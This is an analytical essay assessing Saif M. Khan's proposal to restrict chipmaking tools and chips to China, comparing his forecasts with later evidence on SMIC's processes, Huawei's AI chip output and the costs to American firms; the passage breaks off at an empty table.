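# Saif M. Khan's chip-chokepoint strategy: the criticisms and the replies

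## What Khan proposed and what he predicted

Advanced computer chips run modern artificial intelligence, supercomputers and many weapons systems, and no country makes them alone. In 2020 China imported most of the chips it used and was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies to make more of its own. Its new factories used machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Saif M. Khan, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that these countries should stop selling China the most advanced machines. They would do this through export controls, which forbid selling an item abroad or require a government licence for it. He predicted that China would then keep buying its best chips from abroad, and the sellers could refuse to supply its army and its surveillance agencies. Khan made this case most fully in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), after two shorter papers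 in 2019 and 2020.

Khan trained in physics and law and spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown's technology policy centre. CSET lists him as a former research fellow, and he still held that post around March 2021. He later entered government, serving as Director for Technology and National Security at the White House National Security Council, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory where he was a visiting professor. He also advised the Secretary on critical and emerging technologies at the Commerce Department, which writes American export controls. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where he is now a fellow, describes him in its profile *Saif Khan* as the Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. The profiles give no dates for the government posts.

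### Chipmaking and its chokepoints

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying up to billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. A factory builds the chip in layers. For each layer, workers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a plate called a photomask onto the wafer. Other machines etch material away, deposit new material or implant charged atoms, and inspection machines look for faults. The industry names each generation of this process, or node, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced chip, and each new node packs transistors roughly twice as densely as the last.

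Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines, at more than $100 million each. The older method, immersion lithography with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, can reach 7 nm with repeated exposures. ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon sell those machines. American and Japanese firms dominate much of the remaining equipment market. Japan, the United States and South Korea supply the advanced photoresists, and American firms hold 96 percent of the market for chip design software. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) estimated that China made about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking tools.

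Khan called such inputs chokepoints because China needs them to make advanced chips and can buy them only from the United States and its allies. In an endnote, he listed four features of a robust chokepoint: it is tangible and hard to steal or copy; it is expensive; making it takes talent with implicit know-how, which people acquire by doing the work; and few suppliers produce it, especially where high capital costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out. An EUV machine has all four features, but design software lacks the first because users can pirate it.

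In the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums complained that "chokepoint" has no clear definition and that governments built policy on the concept without testing it. The endnote partly answers the first complaint by offering a way to rank one input above another. But it offers no way to tell how long a chokepoint will last, and Baums's main argument is that none lasts long.

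### Tools first, chips last

Khan set three goals in order, the first of which was to slow the building of Chinese chip factories. The simplest way was for the Netherlands and Japan to withhold both EUV and immersion lithography machines, because a factory that cannot print chips at a given node has no use for the rest of the production line. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could withhold other tools, such as advanced etching, implanting and inspection machines. Khan thought these controls might work for a shorter time, since China's own toolmakers had their best prospects in those areas. Controlling everything together was more complicated, but Washington would be giving up sales of its own while asking its allies to give up theirs, and China would have to replace every kind of tool at once instead of concentrating its subsidies on lithography. Governments could also restrict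 photomasks and photoresists, which a factory must keep buying.

Khan recommended that if these measures failed or proved politically impossible, governments should pursue the second goal, slowing Chinese chip design by withholding design software and licensed designs. He made this a fallback because it could hurt American firms and because of the piracy problem.

Khan wanted to control finished chips last, once China's dependence was secure, and only narrowly. Under his proposal, exporters would refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms working with the military, while sales for peaceful commercial uses would be "broadly permitted". For AI chips, he proposed that sellers report how many each customer bought. Controls would follow for military or dangerously careless users. He also wanted cloud companies to vet large customers, since a Chinese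 buyer could otherwise rent the computing power it could not import.

Khan's CSET colleague Carrick Flynn explained the reason for this order most clearly in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Flynn (2020) argued that a country that loses access to chips but can still buy the tools will make its own chips. His example was the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. After American controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used locally designed ones, and the machine ranked as the world's fastest for two years. The controls had given China's chip industry experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would have earned. Khan added that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than Beijing spent on subsidies. Cutting off that trade would deprive the industries that the policy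 was supposed to protect of revenue they needed.

### Where to draw the line, and on what terms

A control on tools needs a threshold, and Khan compared four. A lower number leaves China able to make better chips on its own.

| Controls apply at and below | Tools that matter | Cost of the chips China could still make, against 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese tool purchases affected, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
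|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion DUV | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Boldest, but only moderately effective in the near term because China already had much capacity |
| 28 nm | Immersion DUV required | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | Tools for newer, three-dimensional transistors | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
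| 5 nm | EUV required | Less than 2 times | None | Hard for China to overcome, but perhaps too little effect on its capacity |

In April 2020, Khan and Flynn asked for a line at 45 nm, but by January 2021 Khan considered 28 or 16 nm more sustainable, with 5 nm as a fallback if China made substantial progress on other tools but not on EUV.

Khan wanted officials to apply a presumption of denial, refusing applications to supply Chinese chip factories unless there was a special reason to approve them. He observed that they usually approved applications under the existing case-by-case policy. Governments should impose only plurilateral controls, meaning ones that all the countries producing an item adopt together, and only on items China could not make itself. He pointed to American controls on satellites, which had sent customers to foreign suppliers. Because the existing 42-member export control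 arrangement included Russia and moved slowly, he proposed a new forum of seven chip-producing economies. Allied-owned factories already in China could be exempt if they obeyed the rules on chips, and public research money would compensate toolmakers. He was willing to give up the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies.

### The predictions

Khan's longest-range forecast concerns lithography. In the December 2019 memo *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) judged that China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. In 2021 he cited a CSET estimate that China would need at least ten years to develop commercial EUV machines and might never manage it, though he allowed that "a surprise is possible". Commercial machines can come long after the first working ones. ASML sold its first EUV machine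 in 2010, but the technology was not ready for mass production until 2020. A Chinese factory producing chips in volume on Chinese EUV machines before 2031 would therefore refute the forecast, but a working prototype would not.

Khan and Flynn expected that Chinese factories without EUV would get no further than 7 nm for the foreseeable future. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was then at 14 nm and has since made 7 nm chips, which is within the limit they predicted.

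The predictions about factory capacity were more dramatic and have weaker support. The 2019 memo predicted that China would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world capacity would drop from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when factories are weighted by the number of transistors they produce. They calculated these figures by taking the existing total and removing all Chinese capacity at 45 nm and below, on the assumption that Chinese firms could not keep imported machines running in the long term without foreign repair services. Their precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that halted operations after American controls in 2018 led foreign toolmakers to withdraw their staff. But Fujian Jinhua was still bringing its first machines online, so its failure is weak evidence about companies with years of experience running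 working lines. By 2021 Khan had softened the claim, writing that capacity below the threshold would "freeze in place or even shrink" and describing the breakdown of existing machines as the more speculative part.

Khan predicted that toolmakers' revenue would fall in the near term but that their long-term losses would be minimal. He reasoned that factories elsewhere would buy the machines China could not.

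Khan also thought Beijing might retaliate by penalising foreign companies or restricting their business, but he considered "drastic action" unlikely because such measures would drive supply chains out of China and deprive it of know-how. He was more cautious about raw materials. The United States got 80 percent of its rare earth imports from China, and he listed restrictions on rare earths and gallium as possible responses, rating the gallium risk as moderate.

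Khan anticipated the objection that critics now press hardest. He listed faster indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese, among China's likely responses, and expected China to pursue it through larger subsidies, more recruitment of foreign talent and more aggressive hacking. He doubted that it would succeed. He argued that controls would deprive Chinese engineers of foreign machines to take apart and advanced factories to learn in, and that replacing every chokepoint at once was so daunting that China might "balk at the expense and difficulty" and import chips instead.

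### How far his influence goes

Baums traces the chokepoint idea, "as far as this author knows", to articles that Flynn and Khan published in 2020, but Khan's own memo dates from December 2019 and cites earlier academic work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use their position in global networks as a weapon. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, a decision Khan and Flynn later praised as a start on their approach. Others were writing about the same dependence, including the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, in *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020).

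The vocabulary of choke points spread. Baums counts 14 uses of the term in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body advising the US government. The commission also singled out chipmaking tools as the best target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) still described American policy as an effort to keep control of chokepoint technologies. Khan held government posts close to the decisions, but his official biographies don't credit him with any particular rule. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) named Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls that followed. The record supports calling Khan an early and detailed advocate of the controls, but it doesn't show that he was their author.

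### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued controls on both chips and the means of making them. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes new licence categories for advanced computing chips, restrictions on items for chipmaking and supercomputers, and wider use of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Berkeley Lab also lists a provision restricting what American citizens and residents could do for Chinese chipmakers. Experts told the *New York Times* that these looked like the broadest export controls in a decade (Swanson, *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, 2022).

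Much of this is recognisably in Khan's paper, including the restrictions on tools and the reach into foreign factories, but the treatment of finished chips is different. Khan wanted to sell them to Chinese companies but not to the Chinese military, whereas the new rules required licences for the most advanced AI chips going to anyone in China. The law firm Gibson Dunn summarises the department's reason as China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. An exemption for civilian buyers protects very little if they pass chips on to the military, and Khan's paper has no full answer to that problem. Khan later opposed selling advanced Nvidia chips to China.

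Washington also changed the order, restricting chips and tools on the same day instead of waiting for the tool controls to work. It acted alone at first, although Khan had made joint action a condition of acting at all. These choices reflected a different aim. Khan wanted China to depend on imported chips so that the sellers would have leverage over it. Sullivan had said a month earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and a government with that goal has less reason to leave the chip trade open.

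The 2022 rules weakened one of the reasons for Khan's forecast about indigenization. He expected China to be reluctant to rebuild the whole supply chain partly because it could buy chips instead, and the rules made the most advanced AI chips harder to buy. Baums argues that the controls gave Chinese chip firms domestic customers with no better supplier, which subsidies had never done. Where those customers are buyers of AI chips, the criticism applies to a measure Khan had advised against, but it applies to his own plan where they are chip factories, because a factory that cannot import tools has a strong reason to try Chinese ones.

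## China's own chipmaking: teardowns and capacity estimates

Before 2022, Chinese chip factories had little reason to buy Chinese machines. Foreign ones worked better, and a factory with inferior tools would lose ground to its competitors. Beijing had been spending money to change this since 2014. In his Stimson Center paper, Baums describes a national chip fund that raised roughly $20 billion and later another $32 billion, with unimpressive results and a good deal of corruption. He contrasts this failure with the effect of the controls. He quotes a Chinese technology blogger, Boss Dai, who says that SMIC and even Huawei, the phone and telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, used to give Chinese suppliers little attention because better foreign products were on sale.

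The market figures fit this account. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report that Chinese firms held only 10 to 15 percent of their home market for chipmaking tools before the controls. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, passing Beijing's target of 30 percent. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40 percent. The authors think most of these sales were probably for older nodes, such as SMIC's 28 nm lines.

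Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, argues in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) that the chokepoint strategy has failed and that Chinese toolmakers are now established. He reasons that toolmakers improve their machines by running them in working factories, and the best Chinese factories used to refuse to run Chinese tools. Then Washington cut off American tools to two Chinese memory makers, YMTC in 2022 and CXMT in January 2025. Both turned to the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura, which gained years of production experience. YMTC now has one production line with only Chinese tools and reportedly plans a whole factory like it. Triolo expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to fill half its floor with domestic machines.

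Khan expected the controls to slow Chinese engineers' learning, but he seems to have underestimated how much they could learn in their own memory plants.

### SMIC's 7 nm chip

The best-known test of the strategy came in late 2023, when Huawei put the Kirin 9000s, a 7 nm processor, into its Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made the processor without an EUV machine.

SMIC used immersion DUV machines, which use 193 nm light and cannot print lines as close together as a 7 nm chip needs. Engineers therefore print a coarse pattern and multiply its lines. They print a row of temporary ridges, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each ridge. Removing the ridges leaves two thin walls for each one, at half the original spacing. Repeating these steps reduces the spacing to a quarter of the original. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller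 than Intel 18A's?*, calculated that SMIC's newest process uses ridges 128 nm apart to make transistor parts about 32 nm apart. Every repetition adds steps and cost, and small misalignments between layers ruin more chips.

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had already used immersion machines for its first 7 nm chips in 2018, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which Khan co-wrote.

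The October 2022 controls also probably didn't prompt the chip, because SMIC was already shipping chips made with an earlier 7 nm process around the middle of 2022, according to Ahmad and Wagner. An older control is a likelier cause. In late 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei needed another manufacturer.

The chip also does not break the 7 nm limit that Khan and Flynn forecast. The Netherlands and Japan withheld only some of the immersion machines that Khan wanted them to deny China. Triolo estimates that SMIC has obtained enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. IFP points out that in October 2025 most Chinese buyers could still order one ASML model capable of making 7 nm chips.

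The Mate 60 Pro is evidence about a strategy that governments had only partly applied. A full ban in 2021 would have limited how many such chips SMIC could make, but it would not have prevented the phone's chip, because SMIC was already making 14 nm chips on immersion machines and would have kept them. Khan predicted that capacity would freeze or shrink, but it has grown. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027. Triolo thinks China as a whole could be close to 100,000 by the end of 2026. Khan's defenders can fairly blame the missing ban for this growth, but a strategy that needs allied governments should also be judged on how likely they are to agree to it.

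### After 7 nm

In December 2025 the trade press reported that SMIC was mass-producing 5 nm-class chips on a process called N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor that month, found that N+3 was an extension of SMIC's 7 nm process and fell well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

Ahmad and Wagner reached the same view in June 2026. They measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC needs extra patterning steps to reach that density, and the finished chip is inefficient, partly because of Huawei's designs. Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's.

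The 7 nm limit may not last. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible next process that would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm, still without EUV. They expect it to be harder and more expensive than the previous step. If SMIC ships it in volume, Khan and Flynn's forecast will have been wrong, even if the chips cost far more than TSMC's.

Huawei has begun to stack one die (piece of silicon) on top of another. Its executive He Tingbo says that this raises the density of the new Kirin 9050 Pro by about 55 percent, counting both layers over the same area. The photographs in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two dies of equal size, which one commentator identifies as N+3 and the older N+2. Huawei had described the technique as splitting the processing circuits between layers. But Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture,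 report says*, reports that the lower die is mostly cache memory and input-output circuits, which is closer to what other chipmakers already do. The gain is still real. Analysts at Bernstein think Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, compared with four years for the previous generation.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has also made SMIC license its two latest processes to a rival, Hua Hong. Controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less once other factories can make the same chips.

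### Lithography and the EUV prototype

SMIC still prints the critical layers of its 7 nm chips on ASML machines. As Khan expected, Chinese firms have caught up sooner in etching machines than in lithography. The Shanghai company SMEE was due to finish a 28 nm immersion machine in late 2022. SMIC received the first one in the summer of 2025, by Triolo's account, and is testing another from a newer firm, Yuliangsheng.

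Forecasts for these machines differ widely. Triolo says mass production could begin in the second half of 2027 if they prove reliable. IFP cites an analyst who doubts that China will win a meaningful share of the immersion market within ten years. IFP also notes that ASML sold its first immersion machine in 2003, long before it had one that could make 7 nm chips. Chinese engineers may need less time than ASML did because they can study finished machines, but SMEE's three-year delay is a reason to doubt that the Chinese machines will arrive on schedule.

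The EUV project is harder to judge because Beijing keeps it secret. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype from parts of older ASML machines. It reportedly produced EUV light by firing lasers at tin, but could not yet make finished wafers. Triolo, who summarises the report, says industry observers have seen no independent proof that it has produced even the light.

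He also lists what a factory would need besides a light source: nearly perfect mirrors, suitable photoresists, defect-free mask materials and the electron-beam machines that write EUV masks. An Intel-owned company and a Japanese one lead the market for these mask writers, and no Chinese supplier appears to have a comparable product. Reuters suggested that a production EUV machine would not be ready before 2030. In Triolo's most optimistic scenario, China makes small volumes of chips below 5 nm in 2027, but he considers this speculative. He thinks Huawei's plans are most consistent with EUV still not being ready for production in 2030. Huawei's turn to stacking is also consistent with that. Khan's forecast about commercial machines therefore still stands.

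### How many AI chips Huawei can make

IFP's reply to the indigenization objection concerns AI chips, where China is much weaker than in phone chips. An AI processor is a large die, so a single flaw wastes more of the wafer. IFP cites estimates of 5 and 20 percent for the yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and puts Nvidia's yield at 60 to 80 percent. Triolo, who disagrees with IFP about almost everything else, has heard similar figures for Ascend, with fewer than ten working dies from a wafer that holds about sixty.

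IFP then compares factory capacity by counting the wafers that each side can process at 7 nm and below and weighting them by transistor density. By this measure, the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's capacity. Adjusting for yield, at 12.5 percent for China and 60 percent for the United States, raises the advantage to 170 to 180 times. This second figure depends heavily on the assumed Chinese yield. It would be about 110 times at a yield of 20 percent and more than 400 times at 5 percent. IFP also assumed that SMIC would stay at its older density, but its N+3 process is roughly a quarter denser.

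IFP added up different chips by converting them into B300-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia B300 chip. "US production" means chips of American design, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. IFP estimated Nvidia's output from its revenue, then scaled it up using Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging. For Huawei, it collected five estimates from banks, news organisations, SemiAnalysis and the Commerce Department.

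| IFP's estimates, October 2025 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| US production, B300-equivalents | 3.67 million | 6.89 million |
| Huawei production, B300-equivalents | 40,000 to 146,000 | 62,000 to 160,000 |
| Huawei as a share of US production | 1 to 4 percent | 1 to 2 percent |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory, stacks | 40,000 | 2.2 million |
| Memory output outside China, relative to China's | 3,090 times | 70 times |

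High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Analysts expected CXMT to produce 2.2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

Many of the AI chips Huawei has sold were not Chinese-made. According to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip by October 2025 had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million of the dies through an intermediary, which Particle News identifies as Sophgo. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* adds that Chinese firms had stockpiled about 11.4 million stacks of Samsung memory.

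These stockpiles were large enough to explain nearly everything Huawei shipped. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Even if all of them were 910Cs, which use two dies each, they would need about 2.6 million dies. IFP concluded that China might not yet have made Huawei's AI chips in volume. Huawei's sales in those two years are therefore better evidence of how well it evaded the controls than of Chinese manufacturing.

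The estimates for 2026 are a better test, because SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within about nine months. It also expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace them, which would leave memory as the main limit. Epoch AI, a research group, agrees about memory and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, it estimates, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. IFP's forecasts for 2026 work out at 1.4 to 3.7 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030, when the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would become the main limit.

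Huawei's own plans are more ambitious. It intended to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. In September 2026 the company moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei also conceded it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is also developing its own memory.

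IFP may have underestimated the combined output of the other Chinese designers, which it put at half of Huawei's. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and CSIS notes that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its own. Cambricon depends on the same SMIC wafers as Huawei and faces the same memory shortage, so part of any increase in its output could come at Huawei's expense.

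All these numbers come from models, and the modellers share inputs. IFP's figures for SMIC's capacity and CXMT's memory trace back to SemiAnalysis, as does one of the five Huawei estimates. Triolo refuses to use SemiAnalysis because he believes it has a stake in showing that the controls work. But he repeats a calculation of three million Chinese AI chips a year that assumes thirty good dies per wafer, at least three times the yield he reports elsewhere in the same article, and most of his sources are anonymous. Teardowns are firmer evidence, but they don't show yield or volume. They may also become rarer, because in October 2025 China's commerce ministry blacklisted TechInsights, according to Triolo, for its reporting on the TSMC dies.

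### Would American sales hold Huawei back?

Some opponents of chip controls conclude from the indigenization argument that if Nvidia could sell good chips in China, Huawei would lose the customers and revenue it needs to improve. IFP addressed this argument in 2025, when Washington was considering allowing sales of the B30A, a chip with about half the processing power of Nvidia's best.

IFP first answered that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it loses few sales to competitors. Huawei's admission in September 2026 suggests that it was still short of chips almost a year later. IFP also argued that Beijing will reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Chinese regulators had already barred purchases of some weaker Nvidia models.

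Events have supported the second answer more strongly than IFP expected. It had predicted that Beijing's restrictions would be brief or limited, because Chinese companies needed the computing power. But CSIS reports that after Washington approved the more powerful H200, Chinese officials told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the two companies were on course to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Huawei's chairman Eric Xu then said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). That could be true even if Huawei's output was low, because Nvidia's sales there had shrunk so much.

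The argument from short supply will weaken once Huawei has enough memory, perhaps towards 2030, because losing customers would then reduce its revenue. American sales could also hurt Huawei sooner by slowing improvements to its software, an effect IFP does not address. IFP says the software is prone to malfunction, and software improves when many developers use it. Developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to put up with Huawei's. But they could buy Nvidia chips only if Beijing allowed it, and Beijing has so far been willing to accept a shortage.

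### China without the controls

The indigenization objection compares the industry China has with the one it would have built without controls, which nobody can observe. For tools, the years before 2022 offer a rough guide. Chinese firms had only 10 to 15 percent of the home market after seven years of state support, and it's difficult to believe their share would have reached 35 percent by 2025 on the old trend. But Beijing was also spending more, and in late 2025 officials began rejecting most plans for new factories with less than half Chinese equipment. The controls probably made that policy easier to impose, and no one has separated their effect from that of Beijing's own efforts.

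For chips, the comparison gives the opposite result. Without controls, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and Huawei could have stayed with TSMC. Huawei's leading phone chip in 2020, the Kirin 9000, used TSMC's 5 nm process. In 2026, the densest process confirmed in a Chinese factory is still less dense than that 5 nm process. Without controls, SMIC would also have had far less work from Huawei and less reason to push its immersion machines so far.

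## Costs to American firms: company accounts and economic models

American chip companies spend 17 to 20 percent of their revenue on research, compared with 7 to 14 percent for companies elsewhere, and earn about 80 percent of that revenue abroad. Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, argue that these large foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American products ahead, and that better products win more sales. In their view, losing the Chinese market would reverse this cycle, because American firms would have less to spend on research while the rivals who took over their Chinese customers would have more. Those rivals would in time win customers in other countries too.

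The American chipmakers' trade association commissioned the study from the Boston Consulting Group. Khan accepted its main point, citing it in 2021 as evidence that broad American controls would send the American industry into decline unless allies matched them.

### What the forecasts assume

Varas and Varadarajan modelled two policies. In the milder one, Washington kept its existing restrictions on Huawei and other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Chinese manufacturers would then look for safer suppliers, and American firms would lose 16 percent of their revenue. Under a complete ban on chip sales to Chinese customers, American firms would lose 37 percent of their revenue, and their research spending would fall by 30 to 60 percent. The losses are large because Chinese companies could already get more than 70 percent of what they bought from non-American suppliers.

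The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has warned that ending chip sales to China would cost $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. Its fact sheet cites the Boston Consulting Group study, so the warning is not independent evidence. The $83 billion is the difference between that study's figures for American revenue before and after a complete ban.

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a separate calculation with newer data. Chinese demand for chips came to $151 billion in 2024, and American firms supplied just over half of it, so a complete break would cost them about $77 billion in the first year. At their usual rate of research spending, that loss would reduce their $56 billion research budget by about $14 billion.

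ITIF also estimated who would pick up the lost sales. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion. These gains depend on the assumption that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule against foreign factories, but it has done so since 2020. Joint controls of the kind Khan wanted would also stop most of these rivals from growing at American expense, but they would not restore the $77 billion in sales lost by American firms.

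No government has adopted a complete ban. Washington restricts advanced chips and leaves most of the trade open, so ITIF's smaller scenarios are more relevant. Losing a tenth of Chinese revenue would cost American firms about $8 billion a year. Losing a quarter would cost them $19 billion and reduce their research spending by about $3 billion.

In the milder of the 2020 forecasts, Varas and Varadarajan expected the Entity List restrictions to cut the American share of the world chip market from 48 to 40 percent, mostly within two or three years. ITIF puts the share at 50.4 percent in 2024, two years after Washington added much stricter controls. American chip revenue rose from $226 billion in 2018 to $318 billion in 2024.

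These figures show that the downward spiral had not begun, though demand for AI chips probably hid some losses from the controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. A study of this kind would have trouble detecting whether research budgets would have grown faster without the controls.

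### Khan's calculation for the toolmakers

Khan expected factories outside China to buy the machines that China could not, so he counted the toolmakers' losses only for the time it would take to build those factories.

He estimated the loss in four steps:

1. Chinese factories would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021.
2. American, Japanese and Dutch firms would receive 94 percent of it, or about $12.5 billion.
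3. Their gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 45 percent. That gave $5.6 billion a year.
4. Sales would stay depressed for two years, for a total of $11.2 billion.

Khan counted margin instead of revenue because a company doesn't have to buy parts for a machine it doesn't build. He arrived at two years by taking the three years needed to build an advanced factory and subtracting three months for orders already waiting, three for advance notice of the controls, and six because toolmakers ship machines before a building is finished.

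Cutting off every factory in China would cost $11.2 billion. Only 8.2 percent of the spending was for production at 16 nm and below, so controls at that level would cost $920 million. Controls at 28 nm would cost $6.3 billion. Khan called the sums "only illustrative" because they depend on how governments apply the controls and how firms react.

Khan proposed that the American government compensate each affected firm with research funding equal to its lost margin. Dutch and Japanese firms would qualify too, which would give their governments a reason to join. In theory, this would leave companies no worse off. But toolmakers would struggle to expand their research quickly, and Khan acknowledged that they might have to use the public money in place of some of their own. They could easily make that substitution with $920 million, but at 28 nm the payments would equal about a third of the industry's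 spending on factory-equipment research over two years.

The predicted drop in sales had not happened by 2024. In Khan's 2021 figures, China provided 15 percent of ASML's revenue, 16 percent of Lam Research's, 18 percent of Tokyo Electron's and 29 percent of Applied Materials'. In 2024, according to IFP, several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China, where companies were stockpiling machines with help from state subsidies.

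This is a poor defence of the strategy, because the toolmakers kept their revenue by continuing to deliver machines of the kind Chinese factories used to expand. Stockpiling also brings purchases forward, so sales may fall later.

Another weakness of Khan's calculation is its assumption that factories outside China replace the ones China cannot build. If China builds those factories anyway and equips them with Chinese machines, the demand does not move abroad and foreign toolmakers lose the sales permanently. Chinese toolmakers' growing share of their home market suggests that this has begun, at least for older nodes.

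### From selling chips to withholding them

Khan expected controls on finished chips to hurt American firms far more than controls on chipmaking tools. A toolmaker can sell to a factory in another country, but a company that can't sell phone or server chips to Chinese customers has no obvious buyers to replace them. At the time, China provided 24 percent of Nvidia's revenue, 26 percent of AMD's and 27 percent of Intel's. Khan warned that broad controls on chips "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

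In October 2025, Khan and three colleagues at IFP opposed letting Nvidia sell China the cut-down B30A. In December, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* against selling the H200, the best chip of the previous generation.

Khan had only partly reversed himself. The 2021 warning was about chips in general, and his plan already allowed some controls on AI chips. But by 2025 he wanted to deny AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies as well. Neither paper's argument addresses the 2021 warning or explains why it no longer applies.

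Two arguments in the papers could explain the change. The first is that AI chips have become scarce. Chips for China need the same factory lines, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as chips for American customers. If manufacturers cannot make more, Nvidia can sell whatever it withholds from China to other customers, and the loss of revenue that worried Khan in 2021 largely disappears.

The other argument, made by IFP, is that a large American lead in computing power lets American companies train better AI models, run more of them and try more research ideas. IFP modelled how sales of the B30A would affect that lead in 2026. It projected that American designers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and sell 75 percent of them, or 5.17 million, to buyers in the United States. Chinese designers would produce 167,000. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times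 as much new computing power as China.

IFP then added sales to China. In its "conservative" case, China buys 26 percent of the chips that Nvidia had planned to make, matching the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. Nvidia accounts for about 63 percent of American production, so China would receive roughly 1.13 million B300-equivalents. That would raise China's total to about 1.3 million, a quarter of the American figure.

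| Sales to China in 2026 | American lead if chipmakers can expand output | American lead if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
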